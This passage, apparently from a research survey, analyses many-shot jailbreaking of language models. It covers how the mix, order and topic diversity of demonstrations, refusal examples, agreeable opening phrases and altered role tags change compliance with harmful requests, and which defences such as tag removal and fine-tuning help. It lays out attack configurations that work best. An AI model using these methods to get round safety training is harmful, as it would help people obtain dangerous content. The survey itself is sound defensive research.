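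### Holding the harmful number fixed

Raising the harmful share at a fixed total adds harmful demonstrations and removes harmless ones at the same time. To find out what the harmless ones do, Dai and Patel kept the number of harmful demonstrations at 8, 16 or 32 and added harmless ones in front. They then fitted a logistic regression to about 42,000 replies per model:

logit P = b0 + b1 log(N_h + 1) + b2 log(N_b + 1)

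P is the probability that the model complies, and logit P is its log odds. The logarithms on the right make each extra demonstration count for less than the one before, and adding 1 keeps them defined when there are no demonstrations. If b2 is zero, harmless demonstrations have no effect, as the harmful-count hypothesis predicts. A positive b2 means amplification, and a negative b2 means dilution.

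| Model | Compliance with no demonstrations | b2 | Effect of 31 benign demonstrations on the odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.8% | −0.178 | × 0.54 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 22.4% | −0.201 | × 0.50 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 15.7% | −0.012 (not significant) | × 0.96 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 10.3% | +0.032 | × 1.12 |

The last column follows from b2 if the logarithms are natural, as is usual. Going from 0 to 31 benign demonstrations raises log(N_b + 1) from 0 to 3.47 (ln 32). For Llama, multiplying 3.47 by −0.178 gives −0.62, and e^(−0.62) is 0.54, so the odds of compliance fall by almost half. If Llama had been answering 50% of harmful requests, it would now answer about 35%. With base-10 logarithms, the odds would be multiplied by 0.76 instead, a smaller drop.

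Llama and Gemma therefore show dilution. The OLMo data are compatible with the harmful-count hypothesis. GPT-OSS-20B shows slight amplification (p = 0.011), but the effect is too small to support much of a conclusion. Dai and Patel guess that its developers may have trained it against prompts full of harmful demonstrations but not against mixed ones.

Dilution is a problem for all four accounts as they stand, because none of them predicts that harmless demonstrations will make a model refuse more. With 16 harmful and 48 harmless demonstrations, Llama complied 10.5 percentage points less often than with no demonstrations. Distraction alone can't explain this result. If harmless exchanges only distracted the model from the harmful ones, adding more of them should bring compliance back towards its level with no demonstrations, but no lower.

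Dai and Patel propose that the harmless exchanges strengthen the persona of a "helpful and harmless assistant", which then refuses. In the mixture described earlier, this means ordinary helpful replies are more probable under the safe part than under the harmful part, though the difference could be tiny. If the odds of compliance follow the odds of the harmful part, each exchange needs to multiply the odds by only 0.98 on average for all 31 to multiply them by 0.54. This makes the persona explanation plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it directly, and the longer prompt could also have contributed.

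It is also possible that Llama and Gemma respond to the proportion of harmful demonstrations. If only the ratio of harmful to harmless demonstrations mattered, b1 would be about equal to −b2. Dai and Patel report b2 but not b1, so we can't test this from their regression table. The regression also assumes that harmless demonstrations have the same proportional effect on the odds whether there are 8 harmful ones or 32. They report b2 only for UltraChat requests, so we don't know whether the evidence for dilution would hold in the control with rewritten requests.

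### Mixed demonstrations with images

Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, varied the share of harmful demonstrations shown to seven models that accept both text and images, including two commercial models, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. With eight demonstrations, the attack success rate rose in every model as the harmful share went from 25% to 100%.

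Zhang and colleagues also varied the number of harmful demonstrations without adding benign ones. Their two experiments together allow a comparison they do not make, between four harmful demonstrations alone and four harmful demonstrations with four benign ones added. The table shows attack success rates for text attacks on four of the models.

| Demonstrations | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-8B | Kimi-VL-A3B |
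| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10.8% | 19.3% | 21.5% | 21.6% |
| 2 harmful, 6 benign | 12.2% | 16.5% | 25.8% | 19.8% |
| 4 harmful, 4 benign | 28.6% | 30.1% | 38.5% | 35.5% |
| 4 harmful | 29.2% | 37.6% | 43.5% | 43.5% |
| 8 harmful | 35.7% | 40.1% | 53.1% | 50.2% |

Adding four benign demonstrations to four harmful ones lowered the rate in all seven models, by 0.6 to 8 points for text attacks. Some of these differences are within the variation between runs, but all are in the direction expected if benign demonstrations dilute the effect of harmful ones.

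Zhang and colleagues altered both the demonstrations and the test requests to make them more effective as attacks, so the study does not isolate the effect of ordinary demonstrations. These changes may explain why the success rates are substantial even with no demonstrations. It is also unclear how closely their benign demonstrations resemble Dai and Patel's. Zhang and colleagues define a demonstration as benign if its reply is more probable under safe behaviour than under harmful behaviour, and they give refusals as an example of what reinforces safe behaviour. Some of the fall could therefore come from refusals rather than harmless help.

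They explain their results with a mixture of safe and harmful behaviour like the one in Wei and colleagues' theorem, but let benign demonstrations count as evidence for the safe part:

log odds = log(λ/(1 − λ)) + k(rα − (1 − r)β)

Each harmful demonstration adds α to the log odds on average, and each benign one subtracts β. If r is the harmful share of the demonstrations, the two effects cancel when rα = (1 − r)β. In the table, two harmful and six benign demonstrations leave the rates nearly unchanged, which would make β about a third of α.

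Setting β to a third of α does not fit every row. With that value, four harmful and four harmless demonstrations together should work about as well as two or three harmful ones alone, but for GPT-5.4 they worked almost as well as four harmful ones alone. Zhang and colleagues also assume that β is positive, so their formula describes dilution but doesn't explain why harmless demonstrations should reduce compliance.

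### The effect of order

Both formulas depend only on the number of demonstrations of each kind, not their order. Dai and Patel tested whether order matters by arranging 32 harmful and 32 harmless demonstrations in five ways. In Llama, OLMo and Gemma, compliance was highest when all the harmful demonstrations came last, next to the test request. Alternating or shuffling the two kinds gave intermediate rates. Compliance was lowest when the harmful demonstrations came first or were in the middle, with 16 harmless ones on either side.

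Moving the harmful demonstrations from the beginning to the end raised compliance by about 35 percentage points in Gemma, 19 in Llama and 13 in OLMo. GPT-OSS-20B again showed almost no change.

Putting the harmful demonstrations in the middle worked about as badly as putting them first, even though they were closer to the test request. In both arrangements, at least the last 16 exchanges were harmless. The latest exchanges therefore seem to affect the models most. Simple accumulation of evidence would not produce this pattern unless older evidence faded.

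The effect of order was especially clear in Gemma when 16 of the 64 demonstrations were harmful. Gemma complied with 51.1% of test requests when those 16 came last, more than double its 22.4% compliance with no demonstrations. When the same 16 were arranged differently, it complied with 22% to 32%.

With 48 harmful demonstrations and 16 harmless ones, Gemma complied slightly more often when the two kinds alternated (72.5%) than when all the harmful ones came last (68.3%). However, the harmless demonstrations ran out halfway through the alternating prompt, so both prompts ended with a long run of harmful ones.

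The regression found no effect of harmless demonstrations on OLMo, but in that experiment they always came before the harmful ones, where they should matter least. Moving 32 harmless demonstrations from before the harmful ones to after them lowered OLMo's compliance by about 13 points. The number of harmful demonstrations is therefore not enough to predict OLMo's behaviour, even if it was enough in the one arrangement the regression covers. The dilution in Llama and Gemma is more striking because it appeared even with the harmless demonstrations at the start of the prompt.

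Recency fits several of the accounts. A model might infer from the latest exchanges that the assistant has begun to answer harmful requests, or it might mostly copy the nearest reply. But copying the form of the nearest reply would not by itself explain why a nearby harmful answer has more effect than a nearby harmless one.

### What safety training changes

OLMo's developers released versions from earlier in its training as well as the finished model, so Dai and Patel could repeat the experiment at three stages. The earliest version had gone through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example replies. The next had also gone through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies to make the preferred one more likely than the other. The finished model had also gone through reinforcement learning that rewards answers that pass an automatic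 check for correctness.

| Stage of OLMo-3.1-32B | b2 | Effect of benign demonstrations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After supervised fine-tuning | +0.092 | Amplification |
| After DPO | −0.011 | Not significant |
| Finished model | −0.012 | Not significant |

After supervised fine-tuning, harmless demonstrations made OLMo more likely to comply with harmful requests, as the general compliance account predicts. By the same calculation as before, 31 harmless demonstrations would multiply the odds of compliance by about 1.37. The effect disappeared after DPO, and reinforcement learning lowered compliance overall without restoring it. The same model can therefore fit the general compliance account at one stage of training and something closer to the answering rule at the next.

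Dai and Patel's abstract describes preference optimisation as "the critical training stage" that prevents amplification. Later in the paper, they say only that the change coincides with this stage. The later claim is better supported, because they tested only one series of models and the experiment cannot show whether DPO itself or the examples used in it made the difference. DPO might have had less effect with other preference data, or supervised fine-tuning might have achieved the same result with better examples.

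Anil and colleagues had earlier studied how safety training affects the power law for harmful demonstrations. They tracked the likelihood of fixed harmful replies on their insult and deception tests during supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Training raised the whole curve of negative log-likelihood, so the harmful replies were less likely at the start of the curve. It did not reduce the exponent α, so further demonstrations still lowered the curve at the same rate.

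A higher starting point can still greatly increase the number of demonstrations an attack needs. If K is zero, α is 0.1 and training raises C by 20%, an attacker would need 1.2^10, or about six, times as many demonstrations to make the harmful reply as likely as before. This could protect a model that accepts only short prompts. An attacker could overcome this protection if the model accepted longer prompts, or by adding another jailbreak to the prompt to lower the starting point.

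Anil and colleagues also trained a model to resist this attack. They fine-tuned it on harmless replies to prompts with up to ten harmful demonstrations, then tested it with up to 30. Again the starting point moved and the exponent hardly changed. Reinforcement learning on similar prompts, with a smaller version of Claude 2.0, gave the same result. However, the fine-tuned model no longer gained anything from demonstrations of harmless behaviour, presumably because it already behaved that way without them.

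In OLMo, DPO removed the effect of harmless demonstrations on harmful compliance, while in Anil and colleagues' models, training left the effect of harmful demonstrations in place. Both could happen in the same model, and the finished OLMo still complies more often as the share of harmful demonstrations rises. Safety training may teach a model to separate harmless help from harmful help but leave it able to learn from examples that harmful requests get answers. The comparison is limited because one study counts refusals and the other measures the likelihood of fixed texts. GPT-OSS-20B was nearly immune at 128 demonstrations, which suggests that newer training may achieve more than Anil and colleagues saw in 2024.

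### Changing the topic

An experimenter can separate the answering rule from harmful information by using demonstrations whose answers would not help with the test request. Anil and colleagues did this with Claude 2.0. Their test requests were all about deception, and their demonstrations came either from discrimination alone or from every category except deception.

The demonstrations about discrimination failed to elicit harmful answers about deception. Those from the mixture of categories worked about as well as in the standard attack, though none of them concerned deception either. Anil and colleagues found the same pattern for most of the categories they tried, and some of them confirmed that diversity matters on a separate benchmark with its own code.

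Harmful information can hardly explain why the mixed demonstrations succeeded, since answers about weapons or drugs contain little that would help someone deceive another person. That the narrow demonstrations failed is a problem for the format and general compliance accounts, because those prompts also contained many exchanges in the usual layout, and the assistant complied in all of them.

Both results fit an answering rule if the model also learns which requests the rule covers. Dozens of answers about discrimination support a rule that the assistant answers requests about discrimination, while the same number spread across many subjects supports a broader rule that includes deception. In the paper-boat example, a model that had seen only answers about boats might still refuse questions about paper planes if its developers had forbidden those too.

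This argument has two weaknesses. Anil and colleagues did not match the style of the replies across categories, so the answers about discrimination may have been in a style poorly suited to questions about deception, while the mixture offered more styles to copy. They also included no harmless demonstrations in this comparison, so although it shows that harmful demonstrations on other topics can work, it does not show how much better they work than harmless ones.

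Zhang and colleagues also found that diverse demonstrations were more effective in the models they tested. With eight harmful text demonstrations, the attack success rate on GPT-5.4 rose from 26% when all eight came from one category to 42% when each came from a different category. They suggest that similar demonstrations are partly redundant, so each adds less evidence. Another possible explanation is that the model learns a rule that covers only the topics shown. In that case, demonstrations from one category should work well for a test request on the same topic, whereas redundancy would make them weak even there. The result doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because using more categories also makes it more likely that one of them matches the test request. Anil and colleagues' test avoids that problem by leaving the target category out of the demonstrations.

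### The same requests with refusals

Refusal demonstrations pair harmful requests with refusals instead of compliance. Wei and colleagues gave Vicuna harmful requests from AdvBench without any jailbreak, so that it refused. They then placed one or two of these exchanges before a different kind of jailbreak.

When the prompt included one example of the assistant refusing a harmful request, the success rate on Vicuna of a jailbreak that adds a string of optimised text to the request fell from 60% to 12%. With two examples, it fell to 4%. The success rate of another jailbreak, in which a second model keeps rewording the request, fell only from 59% to 51% with one example and 48% with two. Harmful requests in the prompt therefore do not by themselves weaken a model's refusals, because their effect depends on how the assistant responds to them.

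Wei and colleagues used two standard benchmarks of harmless tasks to test whether refusal demonstrations make models less helpful in general. On MT-Bench, which rates replies to ordinary instructions out of ten, two refusals changed Vicuna's score from 6.68 to 6.59 and GPT-4's from 8.89 to 9.24. Scores on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, also barely changed. This suggests that the models learned to refuse harmful requests rather than to be unhelpful in general. However, the benchmarks contain few requests that a cautious model might refuse, so requests that only sound harmful would have been a harder test.

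Copying the wording of the refusals could have the same effect, so these results are better evidence about the role of the harmful requests than about whether the model learns a form or a rule.

Refusal demonstrations are much weaker against a long run of harmful answers. Anil and colleagues placed refusals at the start of a prompt with 205 harmful demonstrations, and the attack success rate for deception fell only from 61% to 54%. This could be simply because the harmful demonstrations outnumbered the refusals, but it could also be because the refusals were as far as possible from the test request. Dai and Patel's results on order suggest that the same refusals might reduce attack success more at the end of the prompt. Wei and colleagues mention this placement but did not test it.

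Refusals do not always help either. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, started with two system prompts that told the model to refuse harmful requests. One described the model's role as a safe assistant, and the other described its task as giving safe replies. They added either three refusals or three harmless exchanges to each prompt, then applied six common jailbreaks, none of which relied on demonstrations.

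Example refusals raised the share of safe replies from Qwen-7B-Chat, a small open model, from 94.6% to 99.1% with the role prompt, but lowered it from 96.5% to 82.9% with the task prompt. Three harmless exchanges, such as a question about the capital of France, lowered it more with the task prompt, to 75.3%. But in the newer Qwen3-8B, harmless exchanges with the task prompt raised the share by 4.7 points. Across all the models and benchmarks, the average effects were slightly negative for both kinds of demonstration and both prompts, but they varied widely.

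Wang and colleagues conclude that demonstrations strengthen role prompts and draw attention away from task prompts. They tested only one wording of each prompt and got mixed results, so their conclusion is hard to accept as a general law. They also never tested refusals without a system prompt, so their results do not directly contradict those of Wei and colleagues. They do show that a few exchanges can make a model refuse more or less often, depending on the rest of the prompt. Kim and colleagues also report a contrary result with safe demonstrations in long prompts. A simple count of evidence for and against compliance cannot explain these results, because in such a count a refusal should never favour answering.

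### How far recent models move

Most of these experiments used open models or models that are now old, and a company's strongest model may respond much less to demonstrations. *Involuntary In-Context Learning* (Polyakov and Kuznetsov, 2026), a study from the security company Adversa AI, found that neither plain harmful examples nor an unusual framing worked alone on GPT-5.4, but that combining them did.

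Zhang and colleagues did raise the attack success rate for text on GPT-5.4 with harmful demonstrations, from 10.8% with none to 46.9% with twelve. They had also altered the requests, so this does not show that plain demonstrations would be enough. The two studies used different test requests and judges, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

Demonstrations probably change the behaviour of the latest models even less. OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra describes the model as "significantly more robust to jailbreaks" than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer interactions. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests about cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic found no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity for Claude Fable 5.1. These results concern jailbreaks in general, and a model can resist them because of added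 classifiers as well as its own training, so they don't measure how much demonstrations alone would change its behaviour.

Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 resists misuse better than Sonnet 4.6 overall, but is slightly more susceptible to harmful system prompts and to prefill, where someone else writes the first words of the model's reply.

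## Whether copying the format leads to compliance

In three of Dai and Patel's four models, harmful demonstrations raised compliance more than harmless ones written in much the same style, so response format can be at most part of the explanation there. For format to contribute, demonstrations must make the model copy the form of a reply, and the copied form must make a refusal less likely. There is good evidence for the first step in some models, but the second is harder to establish.

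### Copying the opening words

Dai and Patel tested copying with prompts containing 64 demonstrations, half of them harmful. Every demonstrated reply in a prompt began with the same words, either "Answer:" or "Sure I can help with that!". They checked whether the model's reply to a harmful request began with those words too, and separately used WildGuard to judge whether the model refused. This let them calculate how often each model copied the opening when it refused and when it complied.

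Llama-3.1-8B often copied the demonstrations' opening even when it refused. When the demonstrations used the neutral opening, 86.9% of its refusals began with "Answer:", and when they used the agreeable one, 51.5% began with "Sure I can help with that!" OLMo-3.1-32B copied the agreeable opening less often when it refused. Depending on the share of harmful demonstrations, about 15% to 18% of its refusals had that opening, compared with 54% to 70% of its compliant replies.

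Gemma-4-31B, by contrast, used the agreeable opening in 52.1% of its compliant replies but in only 0.1% of its refusals. GPT-OSS-20B rarely copied either opening, because it answered most harmful requests with a standard refusal.

Llama's refusals show that copying a format is not sufficient for compliance. Gemma shows that copying the opening is not necessary either, since nearly half of its compliant replies began some other way. (Those replies may still have copied the layout or tone of the demonstrations, which this test does not measure.)

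Dai and Patel conclude that the form of Llama's reply is separate from whether it refuses, while in Gemma a refusal overrides whatever form the demonstrations have taught. They add that Gemma copies the opening only after compliance is already settled. The percentages fit this, but they would also fit if copying the opening made Gemma comply. For example, if Gemma complied with 40% of requests, more than 99% of its replies with the agreeable opening would be compliant in either case.

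Varying the share of harmful demonstrations gives a clearer result for Llama. It copied "Answer:" in 86% to 92% of its replies whether a quarter, half or three quarters of the demonstrations were harmful. Over the same range, its compliance rose by 27.5 percentage points, from 10.5 points below its rate with no demonstrations to 17 points above it. The rate of copying hardly changed, so it cannot explain the rise in compliance.

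Use of the agreeable opening depended more on the share of harmful demonstrations. Llama used it in 31.9% of refusals when a quarter of the demonstrations were harmful, and in about half when the share was higher. This suggests that the phrase is partly a format and partly a sign of willingness, as its wording would imply.

Dai and Patel measured compliance on prompts without the added openings, so that the openings would not affect it. Their comparisons therefore show which behaviour a model picks up more readily, but not whether teaching the model an opening makes it comply more often.

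### Whether an agreeable opening raises compliance

Dai and Patel test this in an appendix, but only for the agreeable opening. They compare compliance when the demonstrated replies begin with "Sure I can help with that!" with compliance when the replies have no added opening.

| Model | Change in compliance with the agreeable opening |
| --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3.1-32B | Up 9 to 16 percentage points |
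| GPT-OSS-20B | No effect |
| Gemma-4-31B | Down 19 to 23 percentage points |

The increase in Llama and OLMo is the best direct evidence for the format account. It is also large compared with the effect of the demonstrations. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless demonstrations and no added opening phrase, Llama complied only 7 points more often than with no demonstrations. Adding a short opening phrase to each reply raised compliance by at least another 9 points.

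However, the phrase could work in two ways. Llama may copy it, which leaves few natural ways to continue except by helping. Or the phrase may strengthen the answering rule, because an assistant that begins its reply to a harmful request with "Sure" seems more willing than one that simply answers. Dai and Patel do not report the same comparison with "Answer:", which would help to separate these explanations because that opening expresses no willingness.

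Gemma's result goes against the format account, which predicts that an agreeable opening should make refusals rarer. Dai and Patel guess that the repeated phrase either looked like a jailbreak, which made Gemma more likely to refuse, or disrupted the form Gemma normally uses when it complies. If the second guess is right, format does matter in Gemma, but a format unlike its own makes the demonstrations less effective. Even with the phrase, Gemma complied more often than it did with no demonstrations.

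Anil and colleagues had earlier combined many-shot jailbreaking with another jailbreak that prompts the model to begin its reply with an agreeable phrase. This made harmful replies more likely at every number of demonstrations they tried. But they added the phrase to the final request as well as to the demonstrations, so the model did not have to learn it from the demonstrations.

### Why the first words matter

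A model generates each token based on the preceding text, so the first words of its reply affect the rest. A reply that begins with "I cannot" is likely to continue as a refusal, and one that begins with "Here are the steps" is likely to list steps.

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, studied how much safety training relied on the first few words of a reply in models of the time. They gave two small chat models 330 harmful requests. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and the chat version of Gemma-7B began 96.7% with "I am unable".

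They then gave the base versions of these models, which had no safety training, the first words of a refusal to continue. Llama-2-7B normally gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the requests, but only 2.1% when its reply had to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma-7B, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. The base models had already learned from ordinary text how a refusal continues, so safety training could achieve most of its effect just by making the first few words of a refusal likely.

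To see whether training had produced this shortcut, Qi and colleagues ran the base and chat models over the same harmful answers and compared their predictions token by token. They measured the difference with KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. The divergence was much larger over the first few tokens than later on, so once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model continued it much as the base model would. As the researchers supplied longer beginnings of harmful answers, the chat models' rate of harmful replies rose from near zero to over 50%.

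Qi and colleagues give two reasons why training might work this way. First, people who write example replies do not normally write ones that start to help with a crime and then refuse. Second, in reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal never produces the harmful beginnings that a reward model could penalise, so it gets no practice at recovering from them.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) adds an explanation for why training on even full-length refusals mostly teaches a model their first words. Training on an example reply reduces the sum of −log P over its tokens, where P is the probability the model gives each token given the tokens before it. Suppose that before training, a model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.01 and each later word 0.9 once the refusal has begun. The first word then contributes 4.6 to the sum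 (using natural logarithms) and each later word about 0.1. Because the later words are already likely, training changes their probabilities much less.

The format account is most plausible if safety training mainly makes "I cannot" a likely opening after a harmful request. Demonstrations could then undo much of the training's effect by making a different opening likely. The model would not need to learn a rule about harmful requests or any harmful information from the prompt, so harmless demonstrations with the same opening would also work.

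It also explains why a neutral opening might do little. A model can write "Answer:" and then "I cannot", so copying the opening only delays the refusal. But by the same reasoning, "Sure I can help with that!" should nearly always lead to help, and half of Llama-3.1-8B's refusals began with those words. That model's safety training must therefore affect more than the opening, at least in part.

*Unleashing the Unseen* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that text which makes a model answer harmless requests in a structured layout can also make it answer harmful requests. Text that made a model write verse, however, had little effect on the better-aligned of two models. So the kind of format seems to matter, perhaps because a list of points leads more directly into an answer than a poem does. But the text could also have affected refusals in some way unrelated to the layout.

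### Safety training beyond the opening

Developers can train models to stop partway through a harmful answer. Qi and colleagues did so by adding training examples that begin with a harmful answer and then switch to a refusal. After this training, the chat model's predictions differed from the base model's further into harmful answers than before, and the model often resisted common jailbreaks better.

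A more recent method, which *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) calls Staged-Competence, has an effect well beyond the opening. To measure it, the researchers took unsafe replies and computed, for the token y_t at each position t,

δ(t) = log P_unaligned(y_t) − log P_aligned(y_t)

Both probabilities depend on the request and on the earlier tokens of the reply. A positive δ means safety training made the unsafe token less likely. Between positions 20 and 100, δ averaged 3.3 with the baseline training and 9.0 with the new method. If the logarithms are natural, a typical unsafe token was about 27 times less likely than in the unaligned model after baseline training, and about 8,100 times less likely after the new method. The baseline average is well above zero, so even baseline training affected more than the first few words.

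A copied opening should matter less in a model trained this way, because the model can still refuse later. Dai and Patel tested four models but did not compare versions with deeper and shallower safety training, so we can't check this directly from their results.

An ordinary chat model begins its reply right after the user's prompt, so the choice between refusing and complying falls at that point. A reasoning model writes out its reasoning before it replies and could make the choice anywhere in that reasoning, as *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) points out. GPT-OSS-20B is a reasoning model, which may partly explain why the agreeable opening had no effect on its compliance.

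The first token can still matter a great deal in these models. *First Token Matters* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied two small reasoning models that DeepSeek made by training Qwen and Llama models on the output of its larger R1 model. The vast majority of their replies to harmful requests began with a word like "Okay" or "Alright", even when the model then refused. Forcing the reasoning to begin with a safety-related word, such as "Safety", lowered the attack success rate on a set of harmful requests from 49.2% to 20.1% in the Qwen-based model and from 37.4% to 4.5% in the Llama-based one. Longer phrases, up to eight tokens, were not consistently better.

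Yang and colleagues also trained a single artificial token to make the models safer. When they placed it where the reasoning begins, it cut the rate in the Llama-based model to 2.2%. When they placed a token trained the same way at the front of the user's prompt, the rate was 41.9%, slightly higher than with no token. The start of the reply therefore has an influence that other positions lack, and a demonstration can use that influence only by changing the first words the model produces.

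But the openings in these results carry meaning. "Safety" brings up the subject of harm, whereas "Answer:" does not. An eight-token safety phrase also raised the Llama-based model's error rate on a test of excessive refusal from 5.2% to 22.4%, so it seems to have made the model more cautious in general. The experiments are good evidence that the first words of a reply can steer the rest, but weaker evidence that the format of an opening can do so regardless of its meaning.

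### Changing the role tags

Role tags are also part of a demonstration's format, and experimenters can change them without changing the replies. In the insult test, Anil and colleagues swapped the user and assistant tags, translated the tags into another language, or replaced them with "Question" and "Answer".

Each change substantially shifted the power-law curve up or down, but none made much difference to its slope. The tags therefore affected how likely an insult was from the start, while the model learned from further demonstrations at about the same rate. The unusual tags seemed to make the attack more effective. Anil and colleagues suggest that this is because safety training used the standard tags, so prompts with other tags look less like the conversations in that training.

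Anil and colleagues examined the model's internal activations to find out how it can learn an assistant's behavior from a dialogue with the wrong labels. They calculated the average difference between the activations at user tags and at assistant tags in 1,000 ordinary conversations, which gave them a direction that distinguishes the two roles. They then replaced the tags in 100 other conversations with unrelated words, such as "banana" for the user and "orange" for the assistant.

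Over the first few exchanges, the activations at "banana" moved towards those of a user tag, and the activations at "orange" moved towards those of an assistant tag. This happened even when the assistant's message came first, in which case the model initially reversed the two roles. The model evidently inferred who was speaking from the messages. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) likewise reports that a text's style affects a model's internal representation of who wrote it more than the surrounding tags do.

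The real assistant tag seems to have a special connection with refusal. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted this tag partway through harmful replies and examined the model's activations there. Activations at the tag distinguished harmful replies from harmless ones much more clearly than activations at the last word of the reply, and the difference grew as the reply got longer. Inserting an ordinary token, such as a line break, worked far less well. If safety training depends partly on the standard tags, changing them could weaken it from the start without helping the model learn any faster from the demonstrations. That would produce the pattern Anil and colleagues found.

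### Removing the role tags

A company that hosts a model can delete the real role tags from anything a user types. An attacker then has to invent substitutes, which the model receives as ordinary text in the user's message. Ackerman and Panickssery tested this defence on Llama-3.1-8B, using substitute tags they generated at random for each prompt.

They also fine-tuned the model on about 4,000 examples. Some were many-shot jailbreaks that ended with the assistant refusing or, for the insult test, answering politely. Half of these used the real tags and half used invented ones. The rest were normal conversations and number puzzles to be solved from examples, included to preserve the model's ordinary abilities.

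The table gives the percentage of inappropriate replies when the prompt held as many demonstrations as would reliably fit (28 for the third set of harmful requests and 48 for the others). Each figure comes from 100 test prompts. A range means that the two judges, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo, disagreed.

| Demonstrations | No defence | Real tags removed | Fine-tuned | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
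| Harmful requests, set 1 | 44–46% | 1% | 2% | 2–3% |
| Harmful requests, set 2 | 29% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Harmful requests, set 3 | 21–22% | 0% | 4% | 0–1% |
| Insults | 96–97% | 54–73% | 0–3% | 1–2% |

Removing the real tags almost eliminated harmful answers but left more than half of the insults. The remaining insults show that a model can learn a style of reply from a dialogue entirely inside the user's message. With only four demonstrations, the invented tags made no clear difference to insults.

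More surprisingly, the model hardly ever complied with harmful requests when the prompts used invented tags, even though the demonstrated answers kept the same wording, layout and harmful information. The form and content of the answers were therefore not enough to make it comply. One explanation is that the model complies only if it treats the demonstrated answers as its own earlier replies. When they appear as text that a user has pasted in, they may give it little evidence of how the assistant behaves in this conversation.

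Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that part of the effect arises because a model as small as Llama-3.1-8B cannot always interpret unfamiliar tags, so it may not have recognised the text as a series of requests and answers. They expect the defence to be weaker in larger models. In the insult test, however, the same model did learn from demonstrations with invented tags, which suggests that difficulty with the tags does not fully explain the effect. But insults may be easy to learn even from a dialogue that the model only partly parses.

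Unusual role tags made the attack stronger in Anil and colleagues' study but weaker in Ackerman and Panickssery's. This apparent disagreement may come from the different models or from the different tests, since Anil and colleagues report their result only for insults. Ackerman and Panickssery found that removing the real tags did not significantly flatten the slope for insults, though it did for all three sets of harmful requests.

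Fine-tuning worked on both kinds of demonstration. The downward slope nearly disappeared on three of the four datasets, whereas similar training had hardly changed the slope in Anil and colleagues' experiments. Ackerman and Panickssery attribute this result to the training examples that used invented tags. Without those examples, the fine-tuned model did not generalise beyond its training set.

The fine-tuned model could still learn from its prompt. It did as well as before on a parity task, in which it had to work out from examples alone how to label each position in a string of ones and zeros "odd" or "even". It also refused fewer harmless requests that sounded harmful. Training can therefore suppress what jailbreak demonstrations teach and leave other in-context learning intact, at least over prompts of this length. On the first set of harmful requests, some of the slope remained, and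 Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that jailbreaks would return at around 256 demonstrations, about four times as much text as the model can accept.

This success does not show what the demonstrations taught. Each fine-tuning example contained a whole jailbreak followed by a good reply, so the model could have learned to ignore the format, the answering rule or both. The researchers also tried to mark who wrote each piece of text by adding signals to the model's activations. These signals either had no effect on jailbreaks or disrupted ordinary in-context learning too.

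### When a tag selects the examples

Format can also determine which demonstrations a model follows. In a 2026 experiment, researchers filled a prompt with equal numbers of two kinds of questions and answers. In one kind, the answers gave harmless biographical facts about Adolf Hitler in the first person. In the other, an AI assistant gave ordinary answers, such as that it had no birthplace. The researchers put start and end tags around the Hitler examples only.

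When the final question had the same tags, the model identified itself as Hitler almost every time. When the question had no tags, it stayed closer to its usual assistant persona. The effect reversed when the researchers moved the tags to the assistant's examples, and the model took on the Hitler persona for questions without tags. The tags had no relevant meaning of their own, so the model must have learned from the prompt which examples they went with.

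The experiment did not test whether the model would answer or refuse harmful requests. The researchers also think personas learned from a prompt are largely role-play, in which the model recognises what the user wants and goes along with it. A refusal might be harder to switch off with a tag.

Still, the result complicates the earlier prediction that, under the answering rule, changing the format of the demonstrated answers would not change compliance. A model could learn a narrower rule, that harmful requests get answered when the exchange has a particular format. Compliance would then fall if the final request lacked that format, even though the format itself did not make refusal harder. Experimenters can avoid this ambiguity by making any change to the markers around the demonstrations in the final request too.

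## Whether the length of the prompt explains the effect

Every demonstration also makes the prompt longer. If long prompts weaken refusals by themselves, hundreds of demonstrations could work without teaching the model a format, a rule or a fact. Kim and colleagues make a similar argument. They found that harmless exchanges, essays and even meaningless text could get some models to answer harmful requests.

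### What went into the prompts

Kim and colleagues built each prompt from an instruction, a filling and a harmful request. They lengthened the filling in steps up to about 128,000 tokens, roughly the most the models accept. Their main experiments used six chat models from 2024: Llama-3.1-8B and 70B, Llama-3.2-3B, and Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters. They compared several fillings:

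- harmful questions with answers, drawn from public datasets (512 of them in the longest prompt)
- safe exchanges, in which an assistant answers ordinary questions at about the same length
- an equal mixture of harmful and safe exchanges
- a single exchange, harmful or safe, repeated up to 512 times
- continuous prose, taken from essays by the investor Paul Graham
- lorem ipsum, the Latin-like dummy text that designers use, either as continuous text or arranged as questions and answers.

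The test was meant to use only clearly harmful requests, so it excluded any that a model answered under a neutral instruction, which left 50. Each condition ran five times with the examples shuffled, and GPT-4o judged the replies. On a sample of 500 harmful exchanges, GPT-4o's judgments were right about 96% of the time.

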